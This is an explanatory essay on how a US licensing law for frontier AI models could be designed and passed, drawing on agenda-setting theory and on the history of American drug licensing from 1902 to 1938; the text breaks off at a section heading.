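# When a Licensing Law for Frontier AI Could Pass, and What Would Shape It

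## What an AI license would be

A licensing law for frontier AI would forbid companies to train or release the most capable AI models without the government's permission. Frontier models are general-purpose systems, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, at or near the highest capability reached so far. Many leading developers are based in the United States, where, as of December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Americans have argued since 2023 over whether to change that. Supporters point out that companies already need permission to sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor. Opponents think a similar rule for AI would slow a useful technology and favor the firms that can afford to comply.

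People use "license" for rules of very different strength. In the strict sense, a license is permission that someone must get from the government before doing something, and that the government can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article, describes licensing as authorization for an activity that the law otherwise prohibits, and contrasts it with registration, where a company files information and the government mostly just keeps it on file.

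A rule can work as a license without being called one. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs each product's costs and benefits before it agrees, so registration works as a license. Guha and colleagues note that even a disclosure requirement can act like a license or a ban if only a few firms can afford to comply. The main things to check in any proposal are what happens when the regulator does nothing and what happens when it objects.

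### From safety plans to licenses

Suppose a company, call it Calder, has trained a new model and wants to put it on sale on June 1.

Under the weakest kind of rule, Calder must publish a safety plan. The plan lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Calder publishes the plan and releases the model on June 1. A regulator might fine the company for having no plan or for breaking the one it has, but nobody in government can hold up the release. If the law also requires incident reports and a customer uses the model in July to break into a hospital's network, Calder must tell the regulator within a fixed number of days, but it can keep selling the model.

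Registration requires Calder to file some of its paperwork before release, giving an agency details of the model's design, size and training data. Registration proposals would generally bar anyone from operating an unregistered model, according to Guha and colleagues, so the government could stop Calder if it never filed. But the government could not reject a complete filing on the grounds that the model looked dangerous.

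In an outside audit, independent inspectors check whether Calder actually does what its plan or a government standard requires. A bad report may cost the company money and hurt its reputation, but Calder can still go ahead with the release on June 1 unless the law requires a clean audit first.

Under a notification rule with a waiting period, Calder would lose some control over its release schedule. It might have to tell the regulator in early March that it plans a June release, hand over its test results, and wait 90 days. If the regulator does not act in that time, Calder may release. Similarly, a firm that wants to start testing a new drug on people files with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold.

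Waiting periods matter much more when the regulator also has the power to block a release. An official who reads Calder's test results in March could then order the company not to launch, and Calder would have to fix the problem or fight the order in court. The government still has to act to stop the release. Lawmakers can also extend the power to models already on the market. A bill Representative Ted Lieu sponsored in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

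Premarket approval shifts the burden to the company. Calder submits its evidence, the regulator judges it, and the release stays illegal until the regulator approves it. The FDA handles new drugs this way. Under this scheme, a slow or understaffed agency delays Calder as effectively as a hostile one. AI models fit the scheme less well than drugs do, because developers keep changing them after release. Guha and colleagues point out that an update can alter a model's behavior or its risks, so the regulator would have to decide which updates need a fresh approval.

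The strictest rules require a license for the company itself or for the training run. If Calder needs a license to work on frontier models at all, a regulator that finds poor security can withdraw it and halt every such project at once. Under a training license, Calder would have needed permission months earlier, before the model existed.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for licensing the development of models as well as their deployment. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers use new models internally and test them on small groups, so development and deployment overlap. A company may also never sell a model, and instead sell inventions it made with the model. It cites experimental aircraft as a precedent, because they need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

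*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how a government could introduce a training license in stages. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned training runs. As the risks grew, they would have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear plants do. Later still, they would need approval before starting a run.

 

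Companies would first have to notify the government of planned training runs. As the risks grew, they would have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, much as builders of nuclear plants do. Later, they would need advance approval.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI reached Congress on May 16, 2023, about six months after ChatGPT launched. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, he added that the agency "could take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, praised him afterwards. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory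 moat for AI* objected to the idea the same week.

Anderljung and colleagues followed in July with a more cautious proposal. Their 24 listed contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted safety standards first, then registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, then some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. They thought only the highest-risk activities would justify a license, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. Licensing the models of 2023, they thought, might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and they warned that rushed rules could become fixed too early.

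On September 8, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley announced a framework for legislation, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies would register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes like facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The framework contains no numerical threshold and no grounds for refusing a license, so it is hard to tell how strict the senators meant it to be.

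Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. No federal licensing law followed. When Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he focused on American innovation. Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

### Whom and what a license would cover

The drafter of a licensing law has to choose which act needs permission. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible limits on AI development, considers three: training a model, publishing its weights, and offering access to it through an API. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a developer cannot take them back once they are published. An API lets customers use the model while it stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can still cut them off.

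Proposals also differ in who or what would be licensed. Guha and colleagues describe a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have licensed "dominant" platform companies, defined by monthly users and annual sales. Microsoft suggested licensing both AI models and the large data centers that run them.

The law also needs a threshold to separate the models it covers from the thousands it exempts. The usual measure is computing power, counted as the total arithmetic operations in the training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced later that year used the same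 10²⁶ threshold.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. A training run of that size takes a large data center and budget, so a company knows beforehand that it will cross the threshold, and a regulator has a physical site to inspect.

Computing power is only a stand-in for danger. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that some high-risk systems might fall below the threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by connecting it to other software or training it a little more. Anderljung and colleagues treated computing power as a first filter for this reason and expected regulators to refine it. The Hawley-Blumenthal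 bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

Altman preferred to set the licensing threshold by what a model can do. The law firm Pillsbury reports that his examples included manipulating people and helping create new biological agents. A capability threshold comes closer to the actual worry, but it is harder to write into law. Guha and colleagues found no agreed way to measure something like catastrophic risk. They also compare model testing with car crash tests, which work because engineers know how people use cars, while nobody knows in advance all the uses of a general-purpose model.

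A revenue threshold spares start-ups and is simple to apply, because an agency can check a company's accounts. But it would miss a small firm with a dangerous model.

### How a licensing bill would become law

An agency probably could not create a licensing system by itself. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that AI licensing would need new legislation.

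The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that each bill first goes to the committee or committees that handle its subject, which receive far more bills than they can examine. The chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair can usually stop a bill without a vote by taking no action on it.

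Bills that leave committee still need floor time, which the majority party's leaders control in the House. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that allows no amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting, or under special terms that require only a simple majority. Sponsors have little control over this, so Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

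Passing a bill is harder in the Senate because no rule lets a simple majority end debate on it. Opponents can therefore stall a bill by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. To limit debate, supporters need a cloture vote, which usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. The majority party rarely has 60 seats, so a licensing bill would normally need votes from both parties. The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, in which a senator asks to take up or pass a bill and nobody objects. A single objection defeats the request. When a senator warns the leaders of an objection in advance, this is called a hold.

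Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so sponsors have to consider the president's view from the start. A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress has to start over, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

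Sponsors can shorten the route by attaching a measure to a must-pass bill, usually the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The House normally requires amendments to concern the same subject as the bill unless it waives the rule, while the Senate generally does not. A licensing provision inside the defense bill would not need its own 60 votes at the end, but its supporters would first have to get it into the text and keep opponents from negotiating its removal.

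Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, gives negotiators something to trade, because companies that dislike federal rules may accept some if the same law frees them from separate rules in each state. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft paired preemption with federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

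Whether a licensing law can get through these steps is separate from whether it would be a good law. Guha and colleagues set political feasibility aside and asked whether the government could make licensing work. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of their argument, warns that the necessary agency and standards would take months or years to establish. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) doubts that any government program could certify a model as safe when its own developers cannot predict its failures. Mark and Scher worry more about delay. Congress created the forerunner of today's Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but they fear that if a sufficiently capable AI system caused a disaster, a law passed afterward would come too late.

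## How policy windows open and close

American officials knew that air traffic control was outdated well before the Grand Canyon collision pushed Congress to act. Political scientists have spent decades trying to explain why governments tolerate a known problem for years and then legislate quickly, and their work is directly relevant to AI licensing.

The most widely used explanation comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. Between 1976 and 1979 he conducted 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on federal health and transportation policy. He asked them which problems were taking up their time and tracked how their answers changed from year to year. He published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984.

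Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model, set out in a 1972 paper. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution review of the field, describes the model's idea that in many organizations, problems, solutions and decision-makers move about separately and meet unpredictably. Kingdon thought Washington worked somewhat like this, but with more order. He sorted what he saw into three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another.

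### The three streams

The problem stream consists of the issues officials think the government ought to fix. Kingdon distinguished problems from conditions, which people put up with. A condition becomes a problem when people decide that the government should act on it. That can happen when a statistic such as the accident rate or the cost of a program jumps, when complaints show that an existing program is failing, or after a crash.

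In the policy stream, specialists in universities, government agencies, congressional offices and think tanks work on proposals whether or not anyone has asked for them. They spend years criticizing and recombining each other's ideas, most of which are abandoned. Those that last tend to be workable, affordable and compatible with what the specialists and politicians already believe. Kingdon called the slow work of getting people used to an idea "softening up".

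The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from organized groups and the national mood. Politicians mostly bargain, joining a coalition because they expect to get something or fear being left out, whereas specialists try to persuade each other that a proposal is sound.

A policy window opens when someone has the chance to join the three streams of problems, policies and politics. Kingdon called the people who join them policy entrepreneurs. In a passage that Mintrom (2019) quotes, he defines them by their willingness to invest "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" in the hope of a future return. They may be senators, lobbyists, civil servants or professors.

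Kingdon's case study of health maintenance organizations (HMOs) shows the steps. By 1970 the cost of Medicare and Medicaid was rising fast, and the Nixon administration had no health plan to set against Democratic proposals for national health insurance. Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota physician, offered officials an arrangement that had existed for decades before these costs became a problem, in which a group of doctors looks after its members for a fixed yearly fee. He renamed it the HMO and presented it as a way to control costs through competition. Nixon endorsed the idea in 1971 and signed the HMO Act in 1973.

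In Kingdon's account, proposals often exist before officials take up a problem, because officials who suddenly care about a problem rarely have time to design an answer from scratch. An issue can reach the agenda with only two of the three elements in place, according to the Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, but Kingdon thought it would seldom reach a decision with only two.

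### Why windows open and why they close

Some windows open on a schedule. Congress writes an end date into many programs, including those for highways and aviation, so it has to reopen the law every few years. The annual budget and defense bill also create regular openings. Elections bring in new officials who want to accomplish something in their first year. Nikolaos Zahariadis, a political scientist who has extended Kingdon's work, calls such windows "recurrent" in a passage reproduced in *Policy Windows*, a set of notes on the subject. He contrasts them with "episodic" windows, which a court ruling or a natural catastrophe can open without warning.

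A scheduled window lets supporters of an AI license prepare a text and line up votes beforehand, but advocates for every other cause in Washington know the date too. An unscheduled window may bring much more public pressure, but supporters have to use whatever draft already exists.

Kingdon gave five reasons why windows close. The people involved may feel they have dealt with the problem because they passed a law, even if it does little. They may try, fail, and decide not to spend more time and political capital on it. The event that caused the excitement may drop out of the news. The officials who opened the window may leave office. Or there may be no proposal ready.

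Because proposals to regulate AI vary so much in strength, the risk of passing a weak one matters a good deal. If Congress responded to an AI disaster by requiring companies to publish safety plans, many members would consider the matter closed, and advocates of licensing might wait years for another chance. But Kingdon also saw the opposite effect, which he called spillover. Once lawmakers accept a new principle in one area, its supporters can carry the argument into a neighboring one. A weak law that established federal review of AI models could make a license easier to pass later. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the weak law creates an agency with staff who can see its gaps.

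### Which disasters change the agenda

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a plane crash to a politician's illness. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term so that he could study it. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm could follow, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so insiders have no head start in deciding how to present it.

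Some of the AI harms that people worry about most would not qualify. Job losses spread over several years are not sudden. A dangerous ability that a company discovers in its own tests and keeps secret is not known to the public, even if it worries everyone who has seen the results.

Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, recording how many people each killed, how much property it destroyed and how many people it might affect. He then looked at how much the congressional agenda on the subject grew over the next two years.

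*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reported that most of the events it studied changed which issues dominated discussion in their field, but that a lot depended on who was organized beforehand. A standing community of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to press for safer buildings. No comparable community existed for hurricanes, so Congress talked mainly about relief money.

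The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska shows how groups waiting for an event can use it when it comes. After the spill, environmental groups testified before Congress more often and mentioned it by name. Oil companies testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general. They had good reason to avoid mentioning the *Exxon Valdez*, since television had shown the country oiled birds on a pristine coast. Congress had been arguing over an oil spill law for more than a decade, partly over whether it should preempt state liability laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the spill, and let the states keep their own rules.

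The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant worked out differently. Part of a reactor core melted, but there was no visible damage and by all accounts no one died. Industry representatives willingly testified, arguing that the accident was a success because the backup systems had done their job. People had also taken sides on nuclear power well before 1979. An AI incident that does damage inside a computer network could easily go the same way, with the developer pointing out that its monitoring caught the problem.

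In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) revised his earlier assumption that a disaster reveals its cause and so narrows the debate. After re-examining several cases, he concluded that a disaster often widens the debate, because everyone offers an explanation that suits a solution they already wanted.

Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, more than a year before the commission that investigated them was created. The political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. The hijackers had carried box cutters past airport security and broken into cockpits whose doors did not lock, and Congress addressed both weaknesses. But aviation specialists also used the moment to revive other ideas, from bomb detectors to checks on airport staff.

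After the 1999 Columbine High School shooting, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress settled on tougher penalties and more money for school security. Birkland and his coauthor Regina Lawrence thought Congress chose these measures because it could legislate on them. The First Amendment protects violent entertainment, local governments run the schools, and the gun lobby was strong enough to block gun control.

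A disaster involving AI would probably set off the same contest. If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a regional power grid, one senator might blame the developer for releasing the model and call for licensing. Others could blame the power company's old software, foreign hackers, or the publication of model weights, and each diagnosis would lead to a different bill. Supporters of licensing would need to convince their colleagues that a review before release would have prevented the attack.

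Events that come close together tend to have more effect. The transportation experts Kingdon interviewed mentioned air accidents only in the 1979 interviews, after a midair collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the next year. Birkland suspects the effect eventually fades, because a kind of event that becomes frequent may stop surprising people.

### How attention fades

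*Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public interest in a problem rises and falls in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle." In the first stage, experts and interest groups may already be alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed the problem. In the second, the public becomes alarmed, often after a dramatic event, and is optimistic that society can solve the problem if it tries hard enough. In the third, people realize how much money a solution would take and what large groups would have to sacrifice. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged and others get bored. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional bursts of interest.

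Downs thought only some issues go through the issue-attention cycle. The likely ones have three features: most people do not suffer from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit many people or a powerful few, and it is not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. AI risk seems to have the first two, since few people have been hurt and many use the products, but it may be exciting enough to keep people's attention.

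Opponents of a new law can take advantage of this cycle by waiting. Birkland points out that advocates of change need to get their ideas out quickly, while defenders of the status quo can hold their ground until the pressure eases and people start to ask about costs. Defenders may also argue that acting fast is improper, as the National Rifle Association and its allies do after school shootings when they accuse their opponents of exploiting a tragedy.

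Downs added that agencies and programs created during the enthusiastic stage usually outlast it, which favors the advocates. A licensing office set up in a few hectic months would keep its staff and legal powers after voters had moved on, although its budget would depend on legislators who no longer felt much pressure to fund it generously.

### Insiders, images and venues

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why most policies barely change for decades at a time. According to their theory, punctuated equilibrium, long stable periods end in bursts of rapid change.

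During a stable period, a small group of insiders controls an issue. The group might consist of an agency, the companies it deals with and a friendly congressional committee. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. It depends on institutional rules that keep decisions among the insiders and on an image of the issue that hardly anyone disputes, such as that of a new technology bringing cheap goods and good jobs. As long as that image holds, other politicians have little to gain by interfering.

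The monopoly can break up quickly once the image changes. Critics draw attention to a danger, and newspapers cover it. Members of other committees see an opportunity and hold hearings with witnesses the original committee would never have invited. Those hearings generate more bad news, which attracts more politicians. Baumgartner and Jones counted newspaper articles and congressional hearings over several decades and found this sequence in several fields, including nuclear power.

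Critics who cannot win in one venue can look for another, which Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping. A venue is any committee, agency, court or level of government with the authority to decide the issue. Venue shopping explains much of the fighting over preemption of state AI laws, because advocates of regulation have done better in state legislatures than in Congress, and preemption would close that venue.

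Several congressional committees hold hearings on AI and no single agency is in charge of it, unlike nuclear power, which a settled monopoly once ran. AI has fewer insiders to dislodge than an old industry, but it also has no established regulator that could simply take on licensing.

Budgets provide the best evidence for the general pattern. Baumgartner, Jones and James True looked at yearly changes in federal spending by category since the Second World War and found many tiny changes and a few enormous ones, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would produce. But Michael Givel found no such burst of change in American states' tobacco policy from 1990 to 2003, despite a big campaign by health advocates.

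### How well the theory holds up

Researchers have applied Kingdon's model far more often than they have tested it. *A River Runs Through It* (Jones et al., 2016) reviews 311 peer-reviewed articles from 2000 to 2013 that applied the model, covering 65 countries. Many of these mentioned the streams without examining what is supposed to happen inside each, so they did little to show whether the theory is right. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) argues that the model's flexible metaphor, usually considered its great strength, is a weakness because scholars can use it without saying exactly what it means.

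The most serious objection is that the theory explains outcomes only after the fact. Whenever a law passes, a researcher can find a problem, a proposal and a favorable mood, and say that a window opened. When a law fails, the researcher can say that one of these was missing. For example, one could say that the 2023 licensing push stalled because the Hawley-Blumenthal framework was not a full draft, or because of lobbying, the lack of a disaster, or the change of president in 2025. All of these explanations fit the model, so it helps little in choosing between them. Birkland concedes that his own theory of focusing events is "entirely retrodictive", although he thinks someone who knows the event and the policy community well could venture a prediction.

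Critics also doubt that the streams are separate. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller studied school violence policy in Texas school districts and found that people who helped define the problem also tended to help choose the solution. The streams look even less separate in AI. Shaleen Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé summarizes, argue that big technology companies act in every stream at once. They promote some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony fits this description, since he warned about the technology and proposed an agency to license it.

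The streams also respond to some kinds of public opinion more than others. Signé reports a 2024 study in which Daniel Schiff compared discussion of AI on social media with attention to it in Congress. Public discussion of AI's economic effects came before congressional attention, but public discussion of its ethics made no difference to what policymakers discussed.

Another objection is that Kingdon developed the model in the United States. In most parliamentary systems the same parties control the government and the legislature, so the politics stream looks quite different. When Zahariadis applied the model in Europe, he therefore focused on the ideology of the governing parties. The objection hardly matters for a federal AI licensing law, because Kingdon studied the institutions that would have to pass it.

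Kingdon mostly explained how issues reach the agenda, but an issue can stay there for years without becoming law. In *Straightening the Three Streams*, Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer (2015) therefore split the process in two. In an agenda window, a policy entrepreneur joins a problem to a proposal and gets officials to take it up. In a decision window, a politician with real authority, whom they call a political entrepreneur, has to assemble a majority for a specific text. Institutions such as vetoes and second chambers matter mainly in the decision window.

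Separating agenda-setting from adoption made it possible to write testable hypotheses. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis expect adoption to be more likely when the proposal's champion holds an elected leadership position, when voters care about the problem, and when no other body can block the governing party. If another body can block it, they expect the final law to differ more from the original proposal. Zahariadis and Paul Cairney made a separate list for agenda-setting, with signs to look for in each stream, such as a sudden change in an indicator or the absence of organized opposition.

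A more recent revision by Camilla Bakken Øvald (2024), which Signé also describes, fits Congress even better. Øvald argues that an agenda window often produces a loose commitment to act, and that the people who then bargain over it may redefine both the problem and the answer. With the HMO Act, for example, Congress added so many requirements about benefits and enrollment that few HMOs wanted to qualify, and it had to loosen the law in 1976. An American licensing bill needs support from both chambers, usually including 60 senators, and from the president, so its sponsors should expect to lose parts of it during the bargaining.

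### Signs that a window is open

The theory suggests signs to look for, most of them on the public record, but no version of it gives a date or a probability. A licensing bill could pass with several of the following signs missing, but it would need the votes and either the president's signature or a veto override, which is very rare.

1. A sudden, harmful event has occurred that people trace to a frontier model, and officials and the public learned of it at about the same time. Two such events within a year would be a stronger sign.
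2. Members of Congress are saying that the harm happened because nobody in government had to approve the model. If they mostly blame the victim's poor security or a foreign government, the window may be open for some other bill.
3. A complete draft exists, with a threshold, a named agency, deadlines, grounds for refusing a license and a way to pay for the staff. A framework or a set of principles does not count.
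4. The agency could plausibly do the work, because it already tests models or could quickly hire people who do.
5. The chair of a committee with jurisdiction has scheduled a markup. Hearings are much weaker evidence, since chairs hold many of them on subjects they have no intention of legislating about.
6. A party leader or another senior member is spending time on the bill after the headlines have moved on.
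7. Senators from both parties have signed on, enough to make 60 votes realistic, and no one has announced a hold.
8. The president has said that he would sign a bill of this kind, or the White House is helping to write it.
9. There is a vehicle with a deadline, such as the defense bill, and enough weeks remain before the end of the two-year Congress.
10. The large AI companies are divided, or they have agreed to accept a license in exchange for something they want, most likely preemption of state laws.
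11. Congress has not just passed a milder AI law that lets its members tell voters they have dealt with the problem.

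## Drug licensing: stalled bills that passed after disasters

People who call for an "FDA for AI" have in mind today's system for licensing new drugs, which Congress took sixty years to build. The federal government began licensing the makers of vaccines and serums under a 1902 law. From 1938 a company had to notify the government before it sold a new drug, and from 1962 it had to wait for approval. Each law passed within a year of Americans learning that a medicine had killed or maimed people. In its official history, the FDA says public outcry over a poisonous medicine pushed the 1938 bill through Congress, and that this was neither the first nor the last time such a thing happened.

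Supporters of an AI license could keep a draft bill ready and wait for a disaster. How far they can count on this strategy depends on how much the drug disasters contributed to passing the stalled bills.

### Contaminated antitoxin and the Act of 1902

In the 1890s doctors began treating diphtheria, a throat infection that killed many children, with antitoxin from horse blood. A laboratory injected a horse with diphtheria toxin, waited until its blood could neutralize the poison, then bled it and bottled the serum. City health departments made some of the American supply and commercial firms made the rest. Doctors injected the serum, so contamination could be fatal.

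According to *Biologics Centennial* (Junod, 2002), a five-year-old girl died of tetanus in the St. Louis city hospital in the autumn of 1901 after a dose of antitoxin. Investigators traced the serum to a horse named Jim, which the city had destroyed after it caught tetanus. Two officials had let some of Jim's last serum go out anyway, and twelve more children died. Soon afterwards, nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine.

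Doctors and journalists had already complained about the quality of these products, but according to Junod "nothing lay on the table but talk". The Public Health Service had considered drafting a bill but had not done so. The medical society of the District of Columbia proposed one, and the city's commissioners took it to the House and Senate committees that oversaw the District. Those committees were an odd venue for a national health law, but they were available because Congress governed Washington directly. Congress passed the bill without consulting the Public Health Service, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it with almost no publicity on July 1, 1902, about eight months after the St. Louis deaths.

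In the first of the three cases, there was no stalled draft. Manufacturers probably had little reason to fight the bill, because it was short, their industry was young, and parents would stop buying the serum if they feared it.

The Biologics Control Act required firms to get a federal license for their establishments before selling serums or vaccines across state lines, and to put an expiration date on each package. The surgeons general of the Army, the Navy and the Marine Hospital Service sat on a board that wrote the detailed rules. Congress did not require a separate license for each product until 1944.

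### The bill that left licensing out

Other medicines came under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which punished companies for selling adulterated or mislabeled products. Officials could act only after a product was on sale. A lethal drug was legal as long as it matched its stated strength and its label made no false claims.

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's permission to replace the law. Officials at the FDA, then part of Tugwell's department, drafted a bill with government lawyers and three outside advisers. One of the advisers, a law professor named Cavers, later described the whole campaign in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, where he admits his bias as a participant.

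The drafters deliberately left licensing out. Tugwell's group had orders to improve the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations and the Justice Department prosecuted them. Cavers thought licensing, if feasible, would protect consumers far better. But he also thought Congress would never have passed it, and he doubted that the science of the day could support a comprehensive scheme. The bill tightened the rules on labels, advertising, dangerous drugs and cosmetics, but a company could still have put a new drug on sale without telling anyone.

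Even so, the chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees declined to take up the bill. The drafters turned to Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician on the Commerce Committee. He introduced it on June 12, 1933, and later admitted that he had not finished reading it.

Every member of the House had food, drug or cosmetics companies in their district, and several groups had a particular reason to resist.

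Makers of patent medicines, remedies sold directly to the public with bold claims, wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a suspect product in many places at once. Two of the companies most concerned were the Vick Chemical Company in North Carolina and the maker of Listerine in Missouri. In 1935, senators from those states led the fight for an amendment that usually allowed only one seizure of a mislabeled product, and won by 44 votes to 29. Apple growers objected to limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. Newspapers and magazines, which earned a lot from medicine advertisements, mostly ignored or opposed the bill. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

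The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, caused the bill's worst defeat by lobbying hard to keep that job. Both chambers had passed versions of the bill by June 1936, but late on June 20 the House voted 190 to 70 against giving the FDA any control over advertising, and the bill died with that Congress. The Senate passed it again in March 1937, but the House took no action for the rest of the year. Roosevelt had sent Congress one message supporting the bill and otherwise used his influence for other bills.

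Meanwhile, the FDA was trying to build public support for the bill. The law forbade it to spend money on lobbying, so officials assembled an exhibit of labels, advertisements and photographs to show what they lacked the power to stop. A journalist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". One item was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics, who would die if they took it instead of insulin. A jury had acquitted its maker. For four years anyone in Washington could learn about deaths like these, but the bill still did not pass.

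Cavers nevertheless thought some law was coming. Companies depended on their customers' good will, and he believed they feared that defeating a bill outright would make them look as if they had something to hide. Their best tactic was to weaken the bill until it changed little but still satisfied the public, and then let it pass.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs to work against bacterial infections, was sold as tablets and powder. The drug family was already famous because in 1936 the *New York Times* had reported that a related product cured the president's son of a severe throat infection, as *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts. In 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that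 the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical relative of antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance and, according to the FDA, sent out 633 shipments.

Reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association (AMA) on October 11. *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015) reports that FDA inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed. Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

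The government could charge Massengill only with false labeling, because an "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. The company paid fines of $26,100. Gaw notes that it would have committed no crime if it had called the product a "solution".

Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred the sale of any new drug until the government had found it "not unsafe", and the Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. The House put a fuller version from Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky into the main bill.

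The older disputes continued after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress gave the FTC control over the advertising of food, drugs and cosmetics, which settled the 1936 dispute in the industry's favor. The apple growers then won a clause that made regulations so easy to challenge in court that Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace said he would rather keep the old law. House and Senate negotiators softened the clause, and Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, just over eight months after the first reports of deaths.

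Under the new-drug section, a company had to file an application with its safety tests, the drug's ingredients, its manufacturing methods, samples and the proposed label. After a hearing, the secretary of agriculture could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. If he did nothing, the company could start selling 60 days after filing, though he could extend that period to as long as 180 days. He could also suspend a drug later if new evidence showed it was dangerous.

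The 1938 Act was therefore a notification rule with a power to block. The company had to supply the evidence, but if an overworked office missed its deadline, the effect was the same as approval.

### What the deaths of 1937 changed

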